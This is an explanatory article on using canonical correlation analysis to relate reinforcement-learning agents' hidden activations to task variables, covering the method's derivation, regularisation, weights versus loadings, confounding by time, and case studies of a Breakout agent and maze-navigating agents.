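# Canonical correlation analysis for linking neural activations to task variables in trained agents

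## What canonical correlation analysis computes

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two sets of measurements on the same samples. It finds a weighted sum of the variables in each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until there are as many pairs as variables in the smaller set. Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, gave the method its vocabulary and most of its theory. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the underlying geometry to Camille Jordan in 1875. Hotelling had school tests and commodity prices in mind, but geneticists, ecologists, economists, neuroscientists and, more recently, researchers who study artificial agents have since adopted the method.

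An agent here is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It receives observations and chooses actions, and training adjusts it toward actions that earn more reward. The hidden state is the vector of activations inside the network, between observation and action, at one time step. In a recurrent network, the hidden state carries forward from step to step and serves as memory. Nobody specifies what it should contain, so researchers investigate its contents afterwards by comparing it with task variables, which are measured quantities of the environment or the agent's behaviour, such as the velocity of a ball or the path through a maze. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is one way to make this comparison.

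### Two matrices

The experimenter runs the trained agent and collects $n$ samples, usually time steps. The activations of the $p$ hidden units form an $n \times p$ matrix $X$, and the $q$ task variables form an $n \times q$ matrix $Y$. In *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, $X$ holds the activations of an agent playing the video game Breakout, and $Y$ holds the ball's velocity and the number of bricks destroyed. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses maze agents, $Y$ holds a picture of the route taken, drawn on a grid of, say, 21 by 21 cells.

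Correlating every unit with every task variable can miss a variable spread thinly over many units, because it may correlate weakly with each unit but be recoverable almost exactly from their sum. For 256 units and 441 grid cells, this method also produces 112,896 correlations. Comparing low-dimensional plots can also mislead. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), a maze agent's hidden states and a set of behavioural features both formed rings when projected to a few dimensions. The paper uses CCA because such a resemblance may be a coincidence and may not extend to the remaining dimensions.

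### From the objective to the singular value decomposition

Subtract from each column its mean. The covariances among the units are then $\Sigma_{xx} = X^\top X/n$, those among the task variables $\Sigma_{yy} = Y^\top Y/n$, and those between the two sets $\Sigma_{xy} = X^\top Y/n$. For a vector $a$ of $p$ weights and a vector $b$ of $q$ weights, the weighted sums are $Xa$ and $Yb$, and CCA maximises their correlation:

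$$\mathrm{corr}(Xa, Yb) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, a}\;\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, b}}$$

Doubling $a$ changes nothing, since the factor cancels, so one may as well fix the variance of both sums at 1.

What makes the problem awkward is the denominator, in which the units' correlations with one another get mixed up with their correlations with the task. The remedy is to whiten each set, that is, to replace its columns by new ones that have variance 1 and no correlation among themselves. Multiplying $X$ by $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$ does this for the hidden states, and multiplying $Y$ by $\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$ does it for the task variables. In the new coordinates the weights are $\alpha = \Sigma_{xx}^{1/2} a$ and $\beta = \Sigma_{yy}^{1/2} b$, the two square roots in the denominator become the lengths of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the task is to maximise

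$$\alpha^\top K \beta, \qquad K = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{xy}\, \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2},$$

over vectors of length 1. The singular value decomposition solves exactly this. It writes any matrix as $K = \sum_k \rho_k \alpha_k \beta_k^\top$, where the $\alpha_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the $\beta_k$ likewise, and $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the singular values. No choice of unit vectors can push $\alpha^\top K\beta$ above $\rho_1$, and the pair $\alpha_1, \beta_1$ reaches it. The singular values are the canonical correlations. To get back to weights on the original units and task variables, one undoes the whitening: $a_k = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\alpha_k$ and $b_k = \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}\beta_k$. Each pair of weighted sums $Xa_k, Yb_k$ is a canonical mode.

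The last step can also be seen as choosing a rotation for each set, since a whitened set stays white under any rotation. *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) describes CCA as choosing the rotations that make the table of correlations between the whitened sets diagonal.

Later modes are uncorrelated with earlier ones because the singular vectors are perpendicular. Within the hidden states, the covariance of two weighted sums is $a_j^\top \Sigma_{xx} a_k = \alpha_j^\top \alpha_k$, which is zero for different modes. Across the sets it is $a_j^\top \Sigma_{xy} b_k = \alpha_j^\top K \beta_k$, which is also zero. The step-by-step definition requires only that each new sum be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own set, so the result across the sets does not follow immediately from it. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give a short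 proof without matrices. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the first pair, and suppose another sum $u$ of the hidden units, uncorrelated with $u_1$ and of variance 1, had a correlation $d > 0$ with $v_1$. Mix a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $u$ into $u_1$, keeping the variance at 1. The mixture's correlation with $v_1$ is about $\rho_1 + \varepsilon d - \varepsilon^2 \rho_1/2$, which exceeds $\rho_1$ for small $\varepsilon$. But $\rho_1$ was the maximum, so no such $u$ exists.

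The number of modes is at most the number of variables in the smaller set. Hotelling interpreted the number of non-zero canonical correlations as the number of independent components common to the two sets. The modes are unique up to sign as long as their correlations differ. If two correlations are equal, any rotation of the two modes within the plane they span is equally valid, so only the plane is uniquely determined.

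A network of two units is small enough to work through on paper. The case comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, who tell it of two brain-recording channels and a heartbeat that disturbs both. Let unit 1 have the activation $s + d$ and unit 2 the activation $d$, where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ a distractor, independent of each other and each with variance 1. The task variable is $s$. Then

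$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_{yy} = 1, \quad \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $K$ has a single column, $(2, -1)/\sqrt5$. This column has length 1, so the canonical correlation is 1 and $\alpha_1$ is the column itself. Undoing the whitening gives $a_1 = (1, -1)$. The weighted sum is then $(s+d) - d = s$, which recovers the signal exactly by subtracting the distractor.

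### Linear transformations and small variances

Hotelling wanted relations between two sets of variables that stay the same under any invertible linear transformation within each set. For example, he noted that replacing shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown with shoulder height and full stature doesn't affect how the body relates to anything else. In matrix terms, replacing $X$ with $XM$ for any invertible $M$ leaves the same weighted sums available, because applying the weights $M^{-1}a$ to $XM$ gives $XMM^{-1}a = Xa$. The canonical correlations therefore don't change, and the same holds for $Y$. Geometrically, the columns of $X$ and $Y$ each span a subspace of $n$-dimensional space, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these subspaces, which don't depend on the vectors used to span them.

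The weights depend on the choice of coordinates. If we describe the two-unit network by $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the correlation is still 1, but the weights become $(1, 0)$.

The canonical correlation therefore doesn't depend on how much a direction in the hidden state varies. If a direction that accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total variance equals the ball's horizontal velocity, the canonical correlation is 1, just as it would be if that direction accounted for most of the variance. For some purposes, this is the reason to use CCA. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give the example of two radio base stations that both receive a faint signal from a telephone at the boundary between their cells, along with much stronger transmissions from nearby users. A method that ranks components by energy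 discards the faint signal, but CCA can recover it because both stations receive it.

The benefit is less clear for a trained agent. A low-variance direction may be left over from the input and unused by later layers, or a later layer may multiply it by large weights and depend on it heavily. CCA cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only $X$ and $Y$. The same invariance is a contested design choice when researchers use CCA to score the similarity of whole networks.

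Canonical correlation analysis is invariant only to linear transformations. A unit whose activation follows the ball's speed regardless of direction can have zero correlation with the ball's velocity if the ball goes left as often as right. An experimenter who cares about speed therefore has to include speed as a column in $Y$. An angle needs two columns, its sine and its cosine, because a single column of degrees would treat 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart.

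According to Karakasis and Saad, a large canonical correlation by itself shows only that some linear combination of one set of variables agrees with some linear combination of the other. Even that conclusion requires a sample large enough to rule out chance. Concluding more requires a model of how the data were generated. In the standard model, from Francis Bach and Michael Jordan, each set is a linear function of one shared hidden vector plus its own Gaussian noise, which may have any covariance. Under that model, the canonical directions are the maximum-likelihood solution. The model doesn't identify what the shared vector represents, so any label such as "ball velocity" or "the plan" comes from the researcher.

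### One task variable: multiple regression

When $Y$ has a single column, $\Sigma_{yy}$ is just that variable's variance $\sigma_y^2$, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ is a vector of covariances, one per unit. $K$ is then a single column too, and its only singular value is its length:

$$\rho_1^2 = \frac{\Sigma_{xy}^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1} \Sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_y^2}, \qquad a_1 \propto \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy}.$$

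The expression on the left is the $R^2$ of a multiple regression of the task variable on the hidden units, and the weights on the right are the regression coefficients up to scale. CCA with one task variable is therefore equivalent to a linear probe fit by least squares, where a linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a named variable from a network's activations. With a single column on each side, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation.

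CCA and separate probes can give different results when $Y$ has several columns. For example, if an agent's grid coordinates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are independent and equally variable, and its network tracks only their sum, CCA would return one mode with a correlation of 1, for $p_1 + p_2$, and a second with a correlation of 0, for $p_1 - p_2$. This describes the network correctly. Separate probes for $p_1$ and $p_2$ would each reach a correlation of about 0.71, which might suggest that the network encodes both coordinates moderately well. In general, as Hotelling put it, the largest canonical correlation is the best multiple correlation one can get when free to choose which combination of the other set to predict.

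A researcher who fits a probe chooses the target in advance, whereas CCA computes the target from the data along with the weights on the units. With 441 grid cells to combine, CCA may produce a target that no one would have thought to choose, so the task-side weights $b$ need as much scrutiny as the weights on the units.

### Ridge, PCA and partial least squares

These calculations require inverting $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$. The inverse doesn't exist if a unit never activates or two units duplicate each other, and it is unstable if two units are near-duplicates. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024) point out in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* that if one set has as many linearly independent columns as there are samples, some weighted sum of that set matches any weighted sum of the other exactly. Every canonical correlation then equals 1, regardless of how the two sets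 are related. Researchers commonly constrain the method in three ways.

Ridge-regularised CCA, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Hrishikesh Vinod, replaces $\Sigma_{xx}$ with $(1-c)\Sigma_{xx} + cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. It treats $\Sigma_{yy}$ the same way. The added term keeps the variance used for every direction at $c$ or above, so directions in which the data barely vary no longer receive very large weights.

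At $c = 1$ the covariances within each set drop out, leaving a singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_{xy}$. Wells and colleagues call this case partial least squares, a name that also covers a family of related procedures. Partial least squares maximises covariance instead of correlation, and since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, it favours directions with high variance.

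Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance in one set of variables at a time. The researcher keeps the first few components and runs CCA on those alone. Li and colleagues apply PCA to both the hidden states and the route pictures because, they say, it limits overfitting and whitens the data. They also rescale each retained component to variance 1, which makes the within-set covariances identity matrices. CCA then reduces to a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, and the only regularisation comes from limiting the number of components retained.

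A small calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the hidden state has two uncorrelated directions. The strong one has standard deviation 1 and correlates at 0.6 with the task variable, while the faint one has standard deviation 0.1 and correlates at 0.8. The task variable has variance 1, and the two directions together determine it completely. In the results below, the weights are scaled so that the strong direction always receives 0.6.

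| Method | Weight on strong direction | Weight on faint direction | Correlation with the task variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.6 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Ridge CCA, $c = 0.1$ | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Partial least squares | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| PCA to one component, then CCA | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

The faint direction accounts for 64 per cent of the task variable's variance, and three of the four methods lose most or all of it. This is a serious omission if the direction is real, but a useful protection if its correlation of 0.8 is an accident of a small sample. The calculation cannot distinguish between these cases. The three methods also give up Hotelling's invariance. Multiplying the faint direction's values by ten raises the correlation to 1.00 for both ridge CCA and partial least squares, although the information in the hidden state is unchanged. A canonical correlation reported after any of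 these steps therefore depends partly on how the researcher chose to scale the units.

### Weights and loadings

In the two-unit network the weights were $(1, -1)$, although unit 2 does not encode $s$ at all. Its weight is large because it carries only the distractor, which the weighted sum subtracts. The size of a weight therefore does not measure how strongly a unit encodes the task variable. Here it would wrongly suggest that the two units encode $s$ equally, with opposite signs.

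A unit's loading measures encoding. It is the plain correlation between the unit's activation and the canonical weighted sum, which here equals $s$. Unit 1 has covariance 1 with $s$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so its loading is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. Unit 2 has a loading of 0.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels, from a pattern, which records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and its individual weights do not show which of these they contribute to. They convert any linear filter into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the channels. For a canonical sum with variance 1, the pattern is $\Sigma_{xx}a$, which equals $(1, 0)$ in the example. Weights and patterns are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated,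 which hidden units in a trained network rarely are.

The problem does not depend on the symmetry of that example. In a second example from the same paper, two experimental conditions differ in channel 1 but not in channel 2, yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, with the same sign. The paper also reports a simulation of 100 datasets of 64 channels, with a partly overlapping signal and distractor, to test how well different quantities recovered the true layout of the signal. The raw weights of an unregularised classifier correlated with the true layout at 0.44. Regularisation raised that to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. The misleading weights, on channels that held only the distractor, recurred from one dataset to the next and would have passed a significance test.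 More data and stricter statistics do not help here, because these weights are correct for separating the conditions.

CCA behaves the same way on real recordings. Haufe and colleagues used a version of it to relate the electrical activity at one electrode in a macaque's visual cortex to brain scans taken at the same time. The weights on the scan images looked noisy, but the pattern was smooth and followed the anatomy around the electrode.

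It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a unit with a weight of 0 carries no information about $s$. If the example had a unit 3 with activation $s + e$, where $e$ is independent noise of variance 1, that unit would get a weight of 0 because the first two units already recover $s$ perfectly. Its loading would still be 0.71, the same as unit 1's.

Loadings here are correlations, so they shrink when a unit carries other things besides the signal. If the distractor has a variance of 9 instead of 1, unit 1's loading falls to 0.32, even though its activation still contains $s$ at full strength and the covariance stays at 1. For the same reason, plain correlations between channel and signal recovered the layout less well (0.87) in the simulation than covariances did. Wells and colleagues use "loading" for the covariance $\Sigma_{xx}a$ and warn that usage varies. They also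 found, on synthetic data modelled on gut-microbiome measurements, that loadings are easier to estimate than weights, and that very different weights can produce nearly the same canonical sums.

Canonical weights show how much each unit contributes to the weighted sum, in which unit 2 contributes as much as unit 1, but they do not identify the neurons that encode the route. Li and colleagues describe their weights as showing which features, including specific neurons, "contribute most to the alignment", which is true only of contributions to the sum. Their weights also apply to rescaled principal components, so drawing conclusions about neurons requires first converting the weights back to the original units and then using the loadings.

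Neither quantity shows what the agent uses. A later layer of the two-unit network might compute $x_1 - x_2$ and act on the result. Setting unit 2 to zero would then leave the distractor in the agent's estimate of $s$ and could well change its behaviour, even though unit 2 has a loading of 0.

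## A Breakout agent: ball velocity and destroyed bricks

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so an agent has to remember something from earlier frames. It does not have to remember which bricks are left, because every frame shows them. In *Influence-aware memory architectures for deep reinforcement learning in POMDPs*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) designed a network around this difference between the ball and the bricks, and used CCA to check whether the difference also appeared in the trained network. POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Suau de Castro, Congeduti and colleagues (2019) described an earlier version of the network in *Influence-aware Memory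 for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### A memory that need not hold everything

An ordinary recurrent network uses the same vector to choose the current action and to carry memory to the next step, so information the agent needs only for the present decision also enters memory. Suau and colleagues argue that such a network must either ignore useful details of the moment or clutter its memory with them.

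One example is a warehouse robot that collects items before they disappear. The robot sees no countdown, so it has to infer how long each item has been waiting. To do this, it needs to remember when the item was present and whether the robot was at the pick-up point. Given those two histories, its past locations add no useful information, but it still needs its current location to choose its next move.

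The network accordingly has two parts that run side by side. With $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, they compute

$$x_t = F_{\text{ff}}(o_t), \qquad d_t = F_{\text{rec}}(d_{t-1},\, D(o_t)).$$

The feedforward part $F_{\text{ff}}$ receives the whole observation and keeps no state between steps. The recurrent part $F_{\text{rec}}$ receives its own previous state and a selection $D(o_t)$ from the observation. Two linear layers then compute the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward from $x_t$ and $d_t$ together. In Breakout the selection has to follow the ball, so an attention mechanism recomputes it at every step. The mechanism weights each region of the image and passes the weighted average to the recurrent part. The agent learns all this from reward, without labels for the ball or the bricks.

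The main test used flickering Breakout, in which each frame turns black with probability one half, so the agent has to remember how the ball was moving. The two-part network scored 83 on average, against 21 for an ordinary recurrent network and 27 for a feedforward network that received the last eight frames. These scores compare small networks from around 2020 and don't show what game-playing agents can do now. Suau de Castro and colleagues also tested the two-part network with fixed selection weights in place of attention, and it scored only 26. The improvement in this game therefore came when the network could choose at each step what entered its memory, and running two parts side by side was not enough.

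### What the two parts correlate with

A good score does not show that each part stores what its designers intended. For a traffic-control task, Suau and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the whole road network from the activations, including the roads outside the agent's view, and it did so fairly well. For Breakout, they ran CCA on the ordinary game without flicker, so the memory did not have to retain information through black frames. The attention mechanism also mattered less in this version, where the network scored 339 with it and 296 without it.

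The ball's velocity, computed from its location in two successive frames, gave a $Y$ with two columns to compare with the recurrent activations $d_t$. The first two canonical components correlated with velocity at 0.98 and 0.90. Plotted on those components, the activations formed four clusters, one for each direction of travel (up-left, up-right, down-left and down-right). The same analysis of the feedforward output $x_t$ and the number of bricks destroyed gave a correlation of 0.96, and the first canonical component rose as more bricks were destroyed.

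The correlations are consistent with the visible clusters. If velocity takes two equally common values along each axis, a correlation of 0.98 puts the two groups of activations about ten within-group standard deviations apart, and a correlation of 0.90 puts them about four apart. Both separations are large enough to produce visible clusters. The clusters show that the memory distinguishes the ball's directions, but not that it registers the ball's speed.

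This setting is favourable for CCA because the designers had a hypothesis about which part should hold which variable, and there are only three columns of variables, all of them named. Velocity has two columns, so two modes cover all of $Y$. If 0.98 and 0.90 are the canonical correlations, a regression on the recurrent activations would predict any combination of horizontal and vertical velocity with a correlation between those two values, so the result doesn't depend on CCA choosing an unexpected combination as its target. With bricks as the only column, the analysis is a multiple regression with an $R^2$ of 0.92. The plot would also have made it easy to see if the hypothesis was wrong, because the four clusters would have merged into two if the memory had lost the ball's horizontal direction.

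Some memory units might hold the ball's present position and others its previous position, with none holding velocity itself. The canonical sum could then subtract one position from the other, as the weights in the two-unit network subtracted the distractor. The correlation would be just as high, since the researchers calculated velocity by the same subtraction. Loadings would help distinguish these cases, because a unit that holds a position correlates only weakly with velocity, but the article gives no loadings. The difference hardly matters for the design hypothesis, because the next layers are linear and can do the subtraction.

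The article does not give the number of frames or episodes analyzed, the number of trained agents, or which version of the network (attention or fixed weights) supplied the activations. It reports no held-out correlation and no comparison with shuffled data. The layer sizes are also uncertain, since the appendix gives 128 feedforward and 128 recurrent units in the text but 256 of each in a table. Suau's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeats the analysis with the same three correlations and fills none of these gaps.

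The gaps make it harder to assess whether the correlation arose by chance. When the target is unrelated to the units, a regression on $p$ units and $n$ independent samples still explains, on average, a share $p/(n-1)$ of the target's variance. A correlation of 0.96 would therefore arise by chance with about 140 independent frames if the layer has 128 units, and with about 280 if it has 256. A few games of Breakout probably yield far more frames than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although successive frames are similar, which reduces the effective number of independent samples.

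### The two missing comparisons

Suau and colleagues conclude that the feedforward part processes information that doesn't require memory, while the recurrent part mainly processes information missing from the current frame. This conclusion covers four pairings, but they report results for only two.

| | Ball velocity | Bricks destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent part | 0.98 and 0.90 | not reported |
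| Feedforward part | not reported | 0.96 |

The reported values would look the same if both parts of the network carried both variables. The architecture makes this unlikely for the feedforward part, which sees one frame at a time and so has little information about motion. It does much less to rule this out for the recurrent part. The attention weights are never exactly zero, so some information about the bricks can enter the memory at every step, and training does not penalise the network for keeping it. The correlation between the recurrent activations and the brick count therefore most needs reporting. A value near 0.96 would undermine the claim that the memory is free of details it does not need.

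Even a faint trace of the brick count could produce a high correlation. The average squared loading measures the size of that trace. It is the share of the units' variance that the canonical sum accounts for, after scaling each unit to variance 1. If that share were large for velocity and tiny for bricks, it would be reasonable to say that the memory represents the ball's velocity much more strongly than the brick count. Running an untrained copy of the network on the same frames would show how much of either variable is present before training.

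None of these correlations can show that the agent uses the information. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained agents on simple control tasks, correlated each unit's activation with the agent's actions, and then set groups of units to zero. In a task that required swinging up a pole on a cart, silencing one group of 20 units out of 400 made the agent fail, yet the correlations between the remaining units and the actions generally rose. Units can therefore correlate strongly with actions even when the agent fails at its task. The Breakout study includes no such intervention.

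### Confounding by time

The number of bricks destroyed can only rise during an episode, so anything else that rises or falls steadily will correlate with it, even if it is unrelated to bricks. Elapsed time is a confounder here, a third variable that moves with both sets of measurements and produces a correlation between them. Ball velocity is much less affected because the ball reverses direction many times in an episode, and a slow drift cannot match those reversals.

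Elapsed time is a more serious confound for the recurrent part of the network than for the feedforward part. The feedforward part has no memory, so it could track time only through something visible, such as the number of lives left. The gaps in the wall are far more prominent in the image, so its correlation of 0.96 probably does reflect the bricks. The activations of a recurrent part can drift over time regardless of what is on the screen, so time could most easily distort the comparison between memory and bricks, which is the one that is missing.

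Partial CCA removes the influence of a known third variable. The researcher collects the variables to hold constant in a matrix $Z$, regresses every column of $X$ and $Y$ on $Z$, and runs CCA on what is left over. In terms of covariances, this means replacing $\Sigma_{xy}$ with

$$\Sigma_{xy\cdot z} = \Sigma_{xy} - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{zy},$$

replacing $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ in the same way, and then proceeding as before. For a single activation $u$, the brick count $b$ and the time $t$, the result is, up to sign, the ordinary partial correlation:

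$$r_{ub\cdot t} = \frac{r_{ub} - r_{ut}\, r_{bt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ut}^2)(1-r_{bt}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that the brick count correlates with time at 0.97 and that two layers encode different signals. The first contains a slightly noisy clock, which correlates with time at 0.99 and therefore with the brick count at $0.99 \times 0.97 = 0.96$. The second contains a slightly noisy brick counter, which also correlates with the brick count at 0.96. Ordinary CCA gives the same result for both layers. After partialling out time, the clock's correlation falls to 0 and the counter's to 0.64. The counter's correlation falls because time accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in the brick count, and the counter's noise is larger relative to the remaining 6 per cent. A fall from 0.96 to 0.64 therefore doesn't show that a layer encodes only time.

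The regression on $Z$ removes only linear effects. Bricks probably disappear quickly at first and more slowly once few remain, and an activation that levels off for some other reason would still share that curve after the researcher had removed a linear trend. Adding the square of time to $Z$ helps, but matching frames by time step works for a trend of any shape. The researcher records many episodes, compares only frames from the same time step, and checks whether activations differ when brick counts do. To do this, the researcher subtracts from each activation and each brick count its average across episodes at that time step, then runs CCA on the deviations. This is equivalent to partial CCA with a separate indicator column in $Z$ for every time step.

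Matching requires episodes that differ. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, every episode from the same start is identical, so each time step always has the same brick count and no amount of data can separate time step from brick count. The on-screen score should not be included in $Z$, because it nearly duplicates the brick count and holding it constant would remove almost all the variation under study. A low partial correlation would then not be evidence that the layer fails to encode the brick count.

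### Correlations that the agent creates

Some correlations between task variables come from the agent's own behaviour. A competent Breakout agent moves its paddle toward where the ball will land, so the paddle's position in a single frame gives some indication of the ball's direction. The feedforward output could therefore correlate with velocity without any memory of motion. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this problem policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles into one way of acting, it visits a narrower range of situations, and otherwise unrelated variables become correlated.

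Suau describes a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. At first it needs to remember the signal. Once it always takes one path to the green goal and another to the purple goal, it can choose its next move from its location alone and forget the signal. When he added a patch of ice that pushed trained agents from one path to the other, they could no longer pick the right goal and their average reward fell. CCA on runs without the ice could have found a near-perfect correlation between such an agent's hidden state and the signal, because the agent's location on those two paths indicates the signal.

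Time can substitute for another variable in the same way. In another of his examples, an agent walks a fixed route from a fixed start, so the time step determines its location and is all it needs to act well. A hidden state that only tracks time can solve this task, so the clock in the Breakout calculation is something a trained agent could plausibly learn.

Partial CCA cannot separate variables that always change together in the recordings, so the researcher has to collect recordings in which they vary independently. To separate destroyed bricks from elapsed time in Breakout, one could start the game with half the wall already gone, or restore the bricks late in an episode. The activations of a layer that tracks the bricks would change at once, while those of a layer that tracks time would continue as before.

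## Maze agents: hidden states and the paths they produce

The Breakout study compared activations with three columns of numbers chosen in advance. Two linked studies of maze agents used a much richer description of behaviour, a 441-pixel picture of the whole route, and applied CCA to find which features of the picture correlate with the hidden state. Jin and Liu published the first, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, in April 2025. Li and colleagues extended it in February 2026 to other networks, another training method and video games. Unlike the Breakout study, both include a control in which artificial hidden states produce the right actions without any learning.

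### Random mazes and a memory that carries over

Each maze is a 10 by 10 grid of cells. A program places an obstacle in each cell with 30 per cent probability and discards any maze whose free cells do not all connect. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. When it reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start of the same maze without clearing its hidden state. The agent has to search on its first attempt, but on later attempts it can use what its network has retained. Its training score depends on the length of its last successful route, so remembering the maze can improve its score.

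The 2025 agent is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state it keeps at each step. It has 128 hidden units and a single linear layer that turns the hidden state into probabilities for the four moves. Jin and Liu trained it with an evolution strategy. In each generation, they made 100,000 copies of the network with slightly different weights, ran every copy in 200 new mazes, ranked the copies, and shifted the original network's weights toward those of the better copies. After about 8,000 generations, the agent found near-optimal routes in a wide range of mazes.

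Li and colleagues kept the maze and added games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels of simple arcade games and shows them to the agent as small colour images. Besides GRUs, they trained plain recurrent networks and Mamba networks, a newer recurrent design. They also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm. They plot hidden-state trajectories for eight Procgen games, but the CCA results they label by task come from the maze and Jumper, a platform game.

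### Replaying a route

Both studies sampled hidden states by replay, because states recorded during ordinary play would mix practised routes with detours and searching. An agent that has learned a maze repeats the same route after each reset, so its observations repeat with a period of $T$ steps. The researchers recorded one period of observations and actions, disconnected the network from the maze, and fed it the recorded observations in a loop. Jin and Liu call this cyclic stimulation, and Li and colleagues call it a periodically kicked drive.

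The loop makes the hidden state settle into a cycle if each update, given the same observation, multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $\lambda < 1$. One pass through the loop, which has $T$ updates, then shrinks that distance to at most $\lambda^T$ of its original size, and $m$ passes shrink it to at most $\lambda^{mT}$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one hidden state returns to itself after a full pass, and all others converge to the cycle that starts there. Li and colleagues prove this for any region of hidden states that the updates never leave. In their experiments, different starting states ended in many different cycles, so the trained network must have more than one such region.

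They started from 100,000 random hidden states, ran each through the loop for 1,000 steps, and checked whether it returned to the same place after one more period. In the cycles they kept, the gap was around $10^{-5}$. They then applied an action-consistency filter, which required the network's most probable action to match the action the agent had taken in the maze at every step of the cycle. Most cycles failed this test. These "ghost orbits" are stable responses to the replayed observations, but in a real maze the first wrong move would change what the agent sees and end the repetition.

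Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states around each surviving cycle to get one row of $X$. Each sample is therefore a whole route, whereas in the Breakout study it was a single frame.

### Turning a route into a picture

Routes differ in length, and CCA needs the same number of columns for every sample. Both studies solve this by drawing each route on a grid of 21 by 21 pixels. In the version by Li and colleagues, if $d_k$ is the distance from a pixel to the $k$-th point of the route, the pixel's brightness is

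$$F = \max_k\, g(d_k), \qquad g(d) = \begin{cases} \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\left(1 - d/R\right) & d < R\\ 0 & d \ge R.\end{cases}$$

The brightness is $\alpha$ on the route, falls linearly to $\beta$ as the distance from the route approaches the radius $R$, and is zero beyond $R$. Because we take the maximum instead of the sum, a cell the agent visits twice is no brighter than one it visits once. The Euclidean distance between two pictures measures how much the routes differ. In one test, the distance from the reference route was 2.32 for a route with a small detour and 4.67 for one with a larger detour.

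The picture leaves out the order of the steps, so a loop walked clockwise looks the same as one walked anticlockwise. It also leaves out the obstacles the agent walked around. Because the brightness changes gradually, neighbouring pixels are correlated, and a few principal components probably account for most of the variation. The largest components likely describe coarse features, such as the route's overall direction and length. Li and colleagues ran CCA on the rescaled principal components of the pictures and of the averaged hidden states.

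### Ten high correlations

Jin and Liu used about 4,000 samples and reported correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or more in the leading "5–10" modes, though their plot shows ten. Li and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 samples per setting and found correlations above 0.7 in all of the first ten modes, for both the maze and Procgen. At a correlation of 0.7, the two weighted sums of a mode share about half their variance.

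Ten modes correlated highly with the pictures, so the network must have tracked more than the direction from start to goal, which could produce only one or two such modes. When the researchers coloured the samples by route length and direction, short routes lay near the centre of the leading modes, long routes lay farther out, and direction changed around the ring. They did not name the later modes, which presumably describe finer features of a route's shape.

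Jin and Liu also overlaid the two sets of canonical sums and found a near-exact match. CCA fits the weights to make the two sets match, so this is not additional evidence. In some plots they also averaged neighbouring samples, which removes scatter and makes the match look closer.

Li and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how they drew the pictures. They tried four radii, from half to one and a half times the original, with three definitions of distance. In all twelve combinations, the leading correlations stayed above 0.85 and declined slowly over ten modes, so these brightness settings did not create the result. But all twelve sets of pictures show the same routes, so the test does not help explain why hidden states and routes correlate.

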